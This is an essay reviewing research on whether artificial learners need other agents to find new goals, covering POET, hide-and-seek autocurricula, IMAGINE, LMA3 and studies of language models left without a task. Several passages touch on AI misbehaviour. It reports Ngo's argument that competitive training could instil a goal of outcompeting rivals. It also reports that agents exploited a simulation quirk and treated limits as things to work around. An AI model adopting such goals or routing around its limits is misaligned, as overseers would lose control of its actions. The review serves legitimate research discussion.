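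Some of the resulting courses were too hard for a walker to learn from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three of them, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. The best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively, while POET's walkers, which had first learned skills on other courses, scored more than 230 on all three. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling.

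No rival or teacher took part, and the walkers never met. The system did copy successful walkers from one course to another, which Wang and colleagues found was essential for solving the hardest courses. This copying need not be social learning, since a single learner could do much the same by saving its old policies and trying them on new problems.

But the walkers didn't choose their own courses, so each was extrinsic by Sigaud and colleagues' definitions. If we treat the whole system as one agent, it set its own challenges and was arguably autotelic. Colas and colleagues accept this way of redrawing an agent's boundary, arguing that Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, becomes autotelic if one counts the mechanism that adjusts its rewards as part of the agent.

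Even then, POET generated new obstacles more than new goals. The researchers had written the reward, which increased when the walker moved forward and decreased when it tilted, used effort or fell, so every walker on every course had the same goal of reaching the other side. They had also chosen the five features that could vary: stump height, gap width, step height, the number of steps and the roughness of the ground.

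Wang and colleagues didn't think adding rivals would be enough either. They argued that no amount of competition at a fixed task, such as Go or pushing an opponent off a pedestal, would produce a system that could write poetry or invent mathematics. They thought the environment, and eventually the reward, would also have to change.

### When POET ran out of courses

The five features mattered a great deal. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counted how many new courses the system had both created and solved. The original version stopped adding courses after about 20,000 rounds of training. An improved version was still adding them when the experiment ended at 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

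The new version generated its terrain with a small neural network that took a horizontal position and returned the height of the ground there. The network could grow during the run, so in principle it could generate any landscape. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original had stalled because its obstacles could vary in only a few ways.

The researchers had also changed the measure of how new a course was and the rule for copying walkers, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the terrain was responsible. But when they tested each of these changes with the original obstacles, the system reached the same variety and difficulty as before, using 82% more computation with the new measure and 20% less with the new copying rule. The richer terrain is therefore the most likely reason the improved version kept going.

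Wang and colleagues call the algorithm itself arguably unbounded, but they expect even the improved version to eventually run out of new courses that a two-legged walker could physically cross. They attribute the slowdown after 30,000 rounds to the time needed to master harder courses, not to this physical limit, because the system makes new courses only after its walkers do well.

POET also shows how hard it is to tell whether a learner is open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many new goals it has found over time and extending the curve. The learner is open-ended if the total keeps rising instead of approaching a limit. But early in the experiment, the original POET did about as well as its successor, so anyone who had stopped the runs then would have judged both to be open-ended.

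### Learning progress in a language model

By 2025, researchers were applying learning progress to language models that act in simulated worlds. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model acted in Little-Zoo, a text world where it could pick up objects and combine them to grow plants and animals. Each goal paired an instruction with a set of objects. "Grow lion", for example, was impossible if the set had no water, because growing a lion took a chain of steps that began with watering a plant.

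The model had 25,000 goals to choose from. About 20,000 were impossible, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. Over 500,000 attempts, it could try each goal an average of 20 times, which is too few to measure progress separately for every goal. MAGELLAN therefore trains a second copy of the language model to predict how likely the first is to succeed. Success at growing one plant also raises the predictions for similar plants. MAGELLAN measures progress by comparing its current prediction for a goal with the prediction an older version would have made.

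With this method, the learner eventually succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goals. It did not reach that rate when it picked goals at random or tracked each one separately. It learned even faster when researchers sorted the goals into groups for it, partly because it could then set aside all the impossible ones at once.

Gaven and colleagues also replaced the learner's goals with a new set at different points in training. In one test, the learner had mastered picking things up and growing plants but still couldn't grow animals, and its progress on every goal was zero. After the change, MAGELLAN's estimates gave it no advantage over the simpler methods, and a learner with the ready-made groups found the next thing to learn sooner. But when the researchers replaced the goals while the learner was making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN identified similar goals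 in the new set, and the learner continued with them.

The learner succeeded at choosing goals, but it didn't invent them. The researchers wrote the goals and the test for reaching them, and they replaced the list when they wanted the learner to have new ones. The learner had also started as a language model trained on human text, so it was never isolated from human influence. That training on text may have mattered less than it seems, because before training in Little-Zoo the model's internal representations showed no clear grouping of the goals, and the method worked poorly when the researchers kept those representations fixed.

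### Solitude, representation or the world?

A lone learner could stop finding new goals because it is alone, because it can describe only certain kinds of goal, or because its world offers no new ones. There is evidence that solitude didn't cause POET's plateau, since the improved version had no more company than the original and kept going at least three times as long. But the experiment doesn't separate the other two explanations, because the researchers' way of describing courses determined both what the world could contain and what challenges the system could set.

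A solitary learner can be limited either by the goals it can represent or by what its world contains. If its goals are all about its charge and position, it will never aim to build a wall, however many stones there are. A learner that can describe towers of any height but has only four stones is limited by the number of stones.

A large number of possible goals doesn't solve the problem either. Five identical stones can be arranged in 376,992 ways on a field of 36 squares, with at most one stone per square. But a learner that can carry a stone to any square can already produce every arrangement, so its progress on each will be close to zero. To keep learning, it needs skills that make other skills possible. Teodorescu and colleagues call this depth, and they also want worlds to have breadth, meaning many different paths to explore. Their example is a simulated world in which an agent learns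 to find its way around, then to grow plants, and eventually to work out the rules of genetics.

Colas and colleagues focus more on representation. A program that picks its goals from what it has already experienced can't deliberately aim much beyond that, which they think severely limits what it discovers. It may still find something new by accident while pursuing another goal, and then add the discovery to its goals. The programs IMAGINE and LMA3 go further by using language to come up with goals, but they rely on a simulated partner or a language model to do it.

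The argument that isolation keeps a learner from inventing goals is more tentative. In their 2021 paper on teachable agents, Sigaud and his co-authors drew on psychologists such as Lev Vygotsky to suggest that social interaction might be necessary for sophisticated forms of intelligence. In their later paper, they claimed only that open-ended learning is harder for an agent that has to discover every new goal or goal space without outside support. This is plausible because a partner can suggest a goal the learner would have taken years to find. But if a partner only makes goals easier to find, a lone learner with enough time might find them too.

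Other agents might be more useful for deciding which goals are worth having. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) put a program in a simulated kitchen where it could learn to freeze and boil water. After each attempt, a "social peer" told the program which goals it had achieved, and the program added these to the ones it could choose. The peer worked best when it mentioned only goals it considered relevant. When it listed everything, the program's memory filled up with minor details and the program made fewer interesting discoveries.

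A solitary program that recorded everything it brought about could have the same trouble. But this peer was only a labelling routine with a list of relevant goals that the researchers had chosen. The program could have used the list without the peer. Game designers did something similar for Burda and colleagues' program when they decided what players would find at the end of a level.

Enhanced POET needed less guidance of this kind. It counted a course as new if the course changed which walkers did best. A walker that keeps one leg raised, for example, wastes energy on flat ground but does well among high stumps. This measure works without any knowledge of stumps or of what people find interesting, but it needs several different walkers to compare. A solitary learner wouldn't have these, although it could save copies of itself as it learned and compare those instead.

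## What do other agents add to an artificial learner's goals?

Other agents could keep giving a learner new goals in two ways. Rivals defeat strategies that had been working, which forces the learner to look for others. Partners can pass on goals that the learner would never have thought of. A learner can have either kind of agent without the other, so it makes sense to study the two effects separately.

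### Rivals and the supply of problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that a learner can get only so much out of a fixed world by itself. Their example is a solitary version of the board game Go, in which one player puts black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, which takes 72 stones, and a player who has discovered this has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after every black one, the white stones get in the way and the game becomes ordinary Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

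An autocurriculum is a series of problems that agents create for each other. Each problem arises when one agent changes its behaviour and so changes which behaviour is best for another. The second agent's old way of earning reward no longer works as well, so if it keeps trying to earn reward, it ends up exploring even if it isn't curious.

Rivals that learn together also tend to set each other problems of the right difficulty. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never get a reward to learn from. Two beginners can beat each other and improve together. By contrast, a single learner in a small, unchanging world usually settles into repeating the same actions in the same situations, which leaves it no new experience to learn from. Curiosity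 can delay this, but someone still has to decide what the learner should be curious about.

Cooperation creates problems too. If several herders share a pasture, each gains by grazing more animals, and together they ruin it. They can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but each herder would rather leave the punishing to the others, so they also need a way to deal with herders who don't do their share of it. A herder alone on an island might still have to avoid overgrazing, but would never need to catch cheats.

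Adapting to other agents doesn't guarantee endless novelty. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock teaches the opponent to play paper, which teaches the first player to play scissors, and soon rock is the best choice again. The players keep adapting but only cycle through the same three strategies. Leibo and colleagues doubt that autocurricula alone produce enough variety, since other animals also have rivals and haven't built up technology as people have. They suggest that people escaped such cycles because human cultures preserve old solutions for a long time.

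### A game of hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment on this idea is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a world with movable boxes, two ramps, and walls whose layout changed from game to game. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

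At each step after that, every hider earned one point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' points were the reverse. Agents also lost points for straying too far outside the play area. The agents earned no points for using boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both.

| Games played | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
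| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and shelter inside |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

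The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. Seekers could ride boxes only because a quirk in the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Seekers standing on a box could grip it and carry it along as they moved.

The seekers changed the hiders' problem without changing the rules. The hiders gain or lose one point on each of 144 steps. Suppose a shelter keeps them out of sight for 120 steps, giving them 120 − 24 = 96 points. Once the seekers can use ramps, the same shelter might hide them for only 44 steps, giving them 44 − 100 = −56. Locking the ramps used to gain the hiders nothing, but it is now worth 152 points if it fully restores the original score.

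Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this world to be curious instead of playing hide-and-seek, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. A single agent moved the boxes a great deal when only their positions counted towards novelty. It moved them much less when their rotation and speed counted too, perhaps because it could then find something new without taking them anywhere. The researchers had to choose by hand the kind of novelty that led to interesting behaviour, whereas competition made the boxes important without such a choice.

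But this doesn't compare the same learner alone and in a group. The curious agents had a different reward, and they and their objects started out in a quarter of the play area. Some of them weren't alone either. Those that counted everything they could observe worked in groups of up to three, and they too moved the boxes much less than the single agent that counted only box positions. These groups had no reason to compete, so if anything, the result suggests that the rivalry mattered more than having other agents around.

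The advantage was also smaller when the researchers gave trained agents new tasks. Agents with hide-and-seek experience did somewhat better than curiosity-trained or untrained ones on three of five tests, including one that required locking a box and returning to the starting point. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than untrained agents did, although hiders had built shelters for most of their training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned skills in a form that was hard to reuse.

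### Did the hiders want their shelters?

The hiders' reward stayed the same from the first game to the last. They built shelters to keep out of sight, and they locked ramps because seekers could use them to get into the shelters. If these were goals at all, they were instrumental, like fetching a key to get at food. Competing with the seekers gave the hiders new means of earning the reward, but there is no sign that it gave them anything new to want for its own sake.

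The hiders may not have had even instrumental goals. They adapted to different layouts, using whatever boxes and walls each game provided. But they switched strategies over millions of games, as training changed their neural network, and this doesn't show that a hider would fetch another box if its first one got stuck. Locking the ramps before the seekers could move could have been foresight or a learned habit.

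An experimenter could test whether building had become an end in itself by removing the seekers. Hiders with nobody to hide from would earn full points whatever they did, so they might keep building because nothing discouraged it. The experimenter would therefore have to penalize them slightly for moving boxes. If the hiders kept building despite the penalty, and used ramps when there weren't enough boxes, they would have something much closer to a new final goal.

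Competition could also produce a final goal. Richard Ngo suggests in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that agents trained against each other in a small setting might learn to want to outcompete each other, and might keep that goal in a much larger setting. In hide-and-seek, a seeker's reward depends on beating the hiders in every game, so training can't easily separate wanting to see them from wanting to beat them. Wanting to beat others for its own sake would be a fully social goal, because it requires a rival the agent has met or imagined.

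Ngo also predicts that competition would make AI systems more goal-directed in general. An agent with rivals has to change its plans when others interfere with them, and it does better if it considers more plans and looks further ahead than its competitors. But he expects a complex world to favour agents that think ahead even if they have no rivals, so competition would add to an existing pressure.

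Ngo also considers the overall effect of many agents interacting very difficult to predict. Among people, for example, such interaction led to altruism, and some altruists help others without calculating the consequences. A group can also be more goal-directed than its members. Ngo thinks that agents trained mainly to cooperate could together pursue a goal quite effectively even if none of them was very goal-directed alone, but that competition within the group would make this harder.

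### Can a learner be its own company?

The hiders and seekers in the main experiment all ran on copies of one neural network, although each agent saw and acted separately. This is self-play, in which a learner's opponents or partners are copies of itself. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the same six strategies appeared, but the agents needed more games to learn them. The rivalry evidently didn't depend on the agents having different networks.

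AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It began with a network that made poor estimates of which moves were good and who was likely to win. At each turn it used these estimates to search through possible continuations, which helped it find a better move than the network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network on the finished games and played again with the improved estimates.

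Leibo and colleagues report that the chess openings AlphaZero played most often at some intermediate stages of training had disappeared by the end. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that played only Go, rediscovered several sequences of moves that human experts use, then replaced some of them with new variations. AlphaZero also learned to sacrifice pieces for a better position in ways that surprised human players. Yet throughout training it was trying to win, or at least was rewarded for winning.

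Whether AlphaZero learned alone depends on which effect of other agents is meant. It trained by self-play, against an opponent that chose moves to defeat it, so it faced the same kind of pressure as a player with a rival. But the opponent had no information that AlphaZero lacked, so it couldn't pass on anything about a game AlphaZero had never played. Because a lone system can sometimes supply its own rivals, a learner that needs an opponent doesn't necessarily need other agents.

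The solitary learner would find it harder than AlphaZero did to compete against an imaginary rival. AlphaZero could play out whole games because the rules of chess determine exactly what follows each move, whereas the solitary learner would have to predict how its world would respond to the rival. It would also need a reason to compete. An imaginary rival takes no energy from the charging spots, so a learner rewarded only for energy could ignore it. A programmer would have to add a reward for winning, or the learner would have to discover that such contests improved its real performance.

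Self-play has limits even where it works well. A learner that trains only against its latest self may forget how to beat earlier versions, and old strategies can then return, as in rock-paper-scissors, so programmers usually keep a wide range of older copies as opponents. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how AlphaStar went further by drawing opponents from several pools, each of which forced it to learn to handle particular strategies. They also cite evidence that in contests where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best players end up with a small set of strategies that beat each other in a circle. After that, the players meet little that is new.

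They argue that lasting innovation also needs other kinds of relationship, including cooperation, learning from others, and groups that organize their members. In 2024 they conceded that systems of many learning agents still failed to build on earlier innovations as human cultures do. They are therefore proposing what might work, based largely on how people and other organisms evolved.

### Learning what to want from other people's words

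Competition gives a learner reasons to do new things, but the learner won't get the idea of writing a poem or tidying a kitchen from it. People mostly get such ideas from each other, often through language, and some researchers think artificial learners should too.

*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch et al., 2022) contrasts two traditions in the study of children. Jean Piaget emphasized how children set goals for themselves and learn from the physical world, while Lev Vygotsky emphasized the role of other people. In Vygotsky's account, adults first help a child by describing things, directing her attention and suggesting plans. Later she talks herself through tasks aloud, and eventually she does so silently, so that what began as conversation becomes part of how she thinks.

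Colas and colleagues argue that language could help an artificial learner set goals. A word like "red" groups things that otherwise look different, so the learner can aim for any red object instead of one particular arrangement of colours. It can also combine words to describe something it has never seen. Because language carries culture, the learner can find out which of the countless possible goals people have considered worthwhile. A culture also provides smaller rewards on the way to distant ones, such as good grades for a student who hopes to become a scientist.

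Colas and colleagues claim that a machine could not learn human norms, values and customs in social isolation. This is unsurprising, because a learner that never encounters people or their products has no way to find out what people value. But it doesn't show that an isolated machine would have no goals of its own, or that it would run out of them. Colas and colleagues also note that culture can hold a learner back. For example, support for the idea that everything revolves around the Earth delayed acceptance of the alternative.

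### A partner who describes what happened

The program IMAGINE puts part of Vygotsky's account into practice. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) gave it a simulated hand in a flat world with three objects at a time, such as a cat, a cactus or a sofa. The program could move, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. It could make plants grow too, but only with water.

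At the end of each attempt, a simulated partner described what the program had achieved, for example "you grasp red cat". The program dropped the "you" and stored the rest as a possible goal. It also used the descriptions to train a second network to judge whether the program had reached a goal. The program could use this network to reward itself, so the partner never had to give it instructions or points.

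IMAGINE then made new goals by swapping words. After hearing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so from "grasp green tree" it could invent "grow green tree". The researchers had left 64 achievable goals out of the partner's descriptions. Swapping words produced 56 of these, along with 80 goals that were impossible or made no sense, such as "grow red lamp" and "go bottom top".

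The partner had never mentioned growing plants. When the researchers asked IMAGINE to grow them before it had begun to set itself such goals, it brought food and water equally often, as it would have for animals. Once it started practising, its own judging network rewarded it only when the plant grew, so it learned to bring water more often. It also tried to feed the furniture, which the researchers compare to a child feeding a doll.

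On the 64 goals the partner never mentioned, IMAGINE succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 51% for a version that didn't invent goals. Inventing random strings of words gave no detectable benefit, so the improvement came from sensible combinations. The partner's words were useful only if the learner could apply them to new objects. A version whose policy took in the whole scene at once, instead of handling each object separately, succeeded only about 15% of the time, with or without invented goals.

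Like Minsky's older child, IMAGINE could go on practising goals without the partner that had taught it the words. When the partner was present for only the first tenth of the attempts, IMAGINE still did better than the version that had a partner throughout but invented no goals. When the researchers spread the same amount of help over the whole of training, the two did about equally well.

If the partner had never spoken, IMAGINE would have had no sentences to use as goals and no examples from which to learn what counted as success. Its program would have given it a string of random numbers instead of a goal. But this doesn't show that solitary learners in general can't invent goals, because IMAGINE was designed to get all its goals from a partner's descriptions or by recombining them.

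Sigaud and colleagues say IMAGINE got its first goals from its partner and its individuality from recombination, which let it pursue goals the partner never mentioned. But it could only build these goals from the partner's vocabulary. The partner never used the word "flower", so IMAGINE could not invent any of the eight withheld goals that contained it. A solitary learner might avoid this limit by making up its own labels. If it had separate labels for stones, branches, moving things north, and moving things south, it could recombine them too. It would have to find out for itself which things deserved labels, which is much of what the partner taught IMAGINE.

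### A language model in place of a partner

Three years later, in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) replaced the simple partner with ChatGPT, which they treated as a rough model of human culture. Their program, LMA3, acted in a text-based kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and some furniture, with 25 steps per attempt. ChatGPT described up to ten things the program had achieved, suggested harder goals built from ones it had already mastered, and judged whether the program had succeeded.

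In 10,000 attempts, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. Some were simple, such as slicing a yellow potato, and others were abstract, such as wasting food or tidying the kitchen by putting the knife in its drawer. The total exaggerates the variety, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count separately. In a sample that people checked, ChatGPT also misjudged about 9% of successes and about 9% of failures. Still, LMA3 reached nearly all of the 69 ordinary kitchen goals that the researchers had listed but never given to it.

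Colas and colleagues claim that we can't expect agents learning in isolation to represent goals that people care about, or to "bootstrap an open-ended skill learning process on their own". Their results support the first part of this claim better than the second. A program with no access to human language or behaviour would have no reason to count putting a knife in a drawer as tidying up rather than just moving it.

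The experiment shows which kinds of help from a language model were most useful, but not what a learner would do without any, because every version of LMA3 kept ChatGPT as describer and judge. Without ChatGPT's suggestions for harder goals, the program found only slightly less variety. Variety fell further when the researchers replaced elaborate examples in ChatGPT's instructions with plain ones, and dramatically when they stopped asking ChatGPT to reason step by step.

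The only program without ChatGPT had a fixed list of the 69 kitchen goals. It mastered them and stopped there because it couldn't represent any others. A fairer test would give a solitary program no human text but let it describe any change it made in the kitchen, combine those descriptions, and learn to recognize success. If that program ran out of interesting goals much sooner than LMA3 did, the claim about isolation would have better support.

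The harder goals that ChatGPT suggested to LMA3 were all recipes of some kind, with different ingredients or a different theme. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen, which offered little to do except cook. They expect the complexity of the world to become the main limit as goal generation and learning methods improve. ChatGPT gave LMA3 access to a great deal of human culture, but LMA3 evidently still needed a richer world.

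### Could a changing world do the same work?

The obvious reply to the argument from rivalry is that other agents are only one source of change, since weather can ruin a shelter too. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that worlds that adapt to the learner can improve exploration. They cite the example of POET, whose walkers never competed with one another.

New problems help a learner most when they suit its current ability. A seeker that learns to climb into shelters gives the hiders a new problem just when they have solved the old one. Storms that became stronger at random would often be too mild to matter or too severe to survive. POET avoided this by discarding courses that were much too easy or too hard, but its designers had to build that filter. Rivals who learn at a similar pace keep the difficulty suitable without a filter, which makes them convenient but not necessary.

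A lone learner can also create new problems for itself by changing its world. If it builds a wall against the wind, the wall may block its path to a charging spot or collect rainwater that damages its stores. If it uses up the nearest stones, it has to look further away. Leibo and colleagues give a much larger example, in which early organisms filled the air with oxygen and so made new forms of life possible. The organisms didn't need to be rivals to do this. But rainwater, like the rivers in Humphrey's argument, doesn't become a harder problem as the learner improves, so the learner may eventually solve all the problems its work creates.

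Competition also stops producing new strategies if the environment is too simple. Baker and colleagues doubted their agents would go beyond the six strategies without changes to the game. When they varied the layout less, fewer strategies emerged even though the agents still competed, and some hiders only learned to run away using boxes as moving shields.

A changing world is a weaker substitute for transmission from other agents. A lone learner could discover from it that dry branches burn, and might then take up fire-making, but couldn't discover that anyone had ever cooked for pleasure. A partner can pass on in one sentence what other people learned from thousands of years of experiments. Even with unlimited time, a lone learner would have no one to teach it goals that depend on other people's customs, such as cooking a dish the way a particular family always has.

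Learning from others can also reduce variety. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that when inventing something takes a lot of effort, each individual may do better by copying, so the group invents less. They cite work by Nisioti and colleagues, who argue that artificial learners are best at discovering innovations that build on one another when they share experience with a changing set of partners. How often learners are in contact may therefore matter as much as whether they have any contact, and a group might benefit if its members spent some time alone.

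## What do language models do when left without a task, and are they really alone?

LMA3 relied on ChatGPT for ideas about what to do in a kitchen. Other researchers have left language models alone without a task and recorded what they did. Although some of these models can plan long projects, all of them had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the experiments may not directly test whether a solitary mind finds its own goals.

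### Ten cycles with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six leading models of that year, with three runs each. The prompt told the model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run had ten cycles, in which the model could think, save notes to a memory that lasted for the whole run, and message a human operator, who answered but usually didn't start conversations. The model ended each cycle with a private note, which it received at the start of the next. It couldn't run code or change anything outside the experiment.

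In seven of the 18 runs, the model set up a project, such as a system for organizing notes. In four, it experimented on itself. In one Gemini run, for example, the model predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending a message to the operator. It began by reading its own notes instead, so it revised the experiment to predict only the general kind of action. In the other seven runs, the model reflected on its own nature, drawing on theories of consciousness and puzzles about identity.

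| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its nature | Average messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |

The choice of activity depended heavily on the model. Both OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, always chose projects, and Opus always reflected on itself. Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to low values between 0 and 0.2, so runs of the same model should resemble each other. Grok's variety is more surprising, since its temperature was 0.

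One o3 run shows how far a project could go. In the first two cycles, the model decided to build a store of knowledge and picked ant colonies as its topic. Ants mark good routes with scent, and some computer programs find short routes in a similar way. In cycles 3 to 5, the model proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to warn simulated ants away from bad routes, and wrote an algorithm. In cycles 6 and 7, it analysed a simple case with two routes to work out when the algorithm would settle and when it would swing back and forth. It also concluded that the warning scent could act as a safety shield for a reinforcement learner. In cycles 8 and 9, it designed an experiment in a grid world and wrote the program for it. In the last cycle, it went through the program step by step without running it, found four bugs, and planned to fix them.

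### Did the models have goals?

The o3 model kept to one project for most of its run and persisted past at least one obstacle. When it couldn't run its program, it found another way to check it. Szeider also reports that models with projects generally treated limits as something to work around. But nobody deliberately blocked a project or offered a model an alternative that meant giving up part of it. The runs therefore meet part of the working test for a goal but don't test the part about trade-offs. An experimenter could delete the notes on the algorithm, or offer the model a rival topic and reduce its memory space if it kept both.

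It is also unclear how much the models chose for themselves. The prompt described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose proactively what to explore. A template instructed it to reflect and plan at the end of each cycle. The system would alert the model if its reflections became too similar, although that rarely happened within ten cycles. A model that invented a project was arguably following the prompt, though the prompt left the choice of project open.

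The models also had few options. A model that can only write, remember and send messages will probably produce either a written project or thoughts about its situation. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns after seeing them, and the boundaries aren't sharp. Grok's project, for instance, was to engineer emotions as functions of its memory.

The operator also influenced some of the runs, so these models were not completely alone. Before the Gemini model experimented on itself, it asked about its purpose, and the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerged when an agent could investigate whatever interested it. In an Opus run, the operator questioned a link the model had drawn to a theorem in logic, and the model turned to scientific theories instead. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the model concluded that limited time makes things matter.

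The o3 runs are better evidence about solitude. o3 averaged 0.7 messages over three runs, or about two in total, so at least one of its three projects went ahead without hearing from the operator. The models that wrote to the operator most were also the ones that never chose projects. Conversation may have drawn them towards questions about themselves, or they may have written more because such questions interested them.

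### With less encouragement

Models do much less when the prompt is plainer. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or already old, folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The records contained problems a model could work on, including undecided reviews and gaps in the data. Each run lasted up to 50 turns. Three of the prompts left the model to choose what to do, and one of these just told it to do what it wanted.

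The models opened the records in 96.9% of these open-ended runs, but they produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they wrote nothing before their turns or time ran out. In a typical run, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folder contents. When given an explicit task, the models produced something in 86.0% of runs.

Models often noticed problems but seldom worked on them, which resembles having a belief without a related desire. Nine of the ten models mentioned at least one of the problems in the records in 72% of their open-ended runs, but worked on one in only 4.3%.

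Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both this study and Szeider's. It stayed active in every cycle of Szeider's runs, but when Kozachek gave it a nearly empty folder in an earlier experiment of her own, it produced a file or a task of its own in only 10.7% of 75 runs. The comparison is rough, because Kozachek and Srivastava didn't count reflection as producing something. Still, it suggests that Szeider's prompt and template caused much of the activity. When the folder contained records, Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32.2% of its runs, so a richer environment seems to have given it more to do. The records didn't have this effect on every model, and across all ten they made no reliable difference.

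Developers train these models to help users, so a model that waits for a user may be doing what its training rewarded, and its idleness shouldn't be blamed on solitude. In about a third of the open-ended runs with records, the model stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, worked on one of the problems in 87% of its runs when prompted to look at the files and see what needed doing, though that prompt is very close to giving it a task.

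In *Does AI Get Bored?*, Kellogg (2025) removed the operator almost completely. The models had "10 hours" to fill, measured by how much they wrote, and the only reply they received was the time remaining. The prompt, which Kellogg published with the transcripts, told them they were alone and nobody would hear them. They frequently collapsed into repetition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began one run by saying it would use the time for reflection and contemplation in solitude, which is roughly what a person in a story might say. However, the models had little to respond to except the time remaining, so the repetition could come from having nothing to work on rather than having nobody to talk to.

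### In conversation with a copy

Developers have also connected models to copies of themselves. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls that when he first let copies of Claude talk freely, every conversation seemed to follow a very similar pattern. The conversations tended to end in what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" state, with expressions of gratitude, cosmic language and strings of symbols.

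In its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes 200 such conversations for each of several models. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and began with some version of an instruction to act freely. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty. Its conversations most often ended with the copies discussing, coherently but repetitively, why they couldn't finish.

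Some pairs started by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but the structure faded within a few turns. Anthropic concludes that, across models, the conversations lacked direction without an external objective. The invented tasks are weak evidence of goals, since the models dropped them when nothing prevented them from continuing. The result also counts against the idea that a companion is enough to keep a model busy. Szeider's o3 pursued its algorithm for longer while sending its operator at most two messages, but it was a different model and had a memory and a planning template.

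Pairing a language model with a copy of itself doesn't seem to change what it talks about much. Opus 4.1 always reflected on its own nature in Szeider's experiment, and consciousness was also its most common topic when Anthropic paired it with a copy. Like AlphaZero's opponent, a copy has nothing new to pass on, and the two models also have no game to win.

Other models also reach the spiritual ending seen in Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Four reached it, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Anthropic, however, reports that the pattern disappeared with the 4.5 generation. The findings may differ because the definitions do. Anthropic looked for all-capitals affirmations, infinity symbols and festive emoji, while Lopez-Sola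 and colleagues had a language model judge whether a conversation had become meditative or shrunk to symbols.

A language model is influenced more by a different model than by a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it drifted towards its own style, whatever the topic. When it debated another model, the two tended to become more alike, but one changed more than the other. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its habit of commenting on the conversation, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. The models mostly affected each other's style, so the experiment doesn't show one model giving another a new goal.

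### Among other agents

AI Digest runs a "village" in which several models have their own computers and share a chat. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes a week in which each model chose its own goal. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard showing the village's activity, and Claude Opus 4.5 exchanged philosophical letters with people. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 set out to clear their inboxes, but the organiser had suggested this as a side-quest, so the goal was only partly their own.

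Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt to receive a file is the best example of persistence in any of these experiments. It tried email, shared links and download programs for two and a half days, and succeeded when another model sent the file through the chat in 24 pieces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account of this attempt, which includes a warning that it may contain mistakes. If the account is accurate, Gemini kept pursuing the same outcome and switched methods each time one failed.

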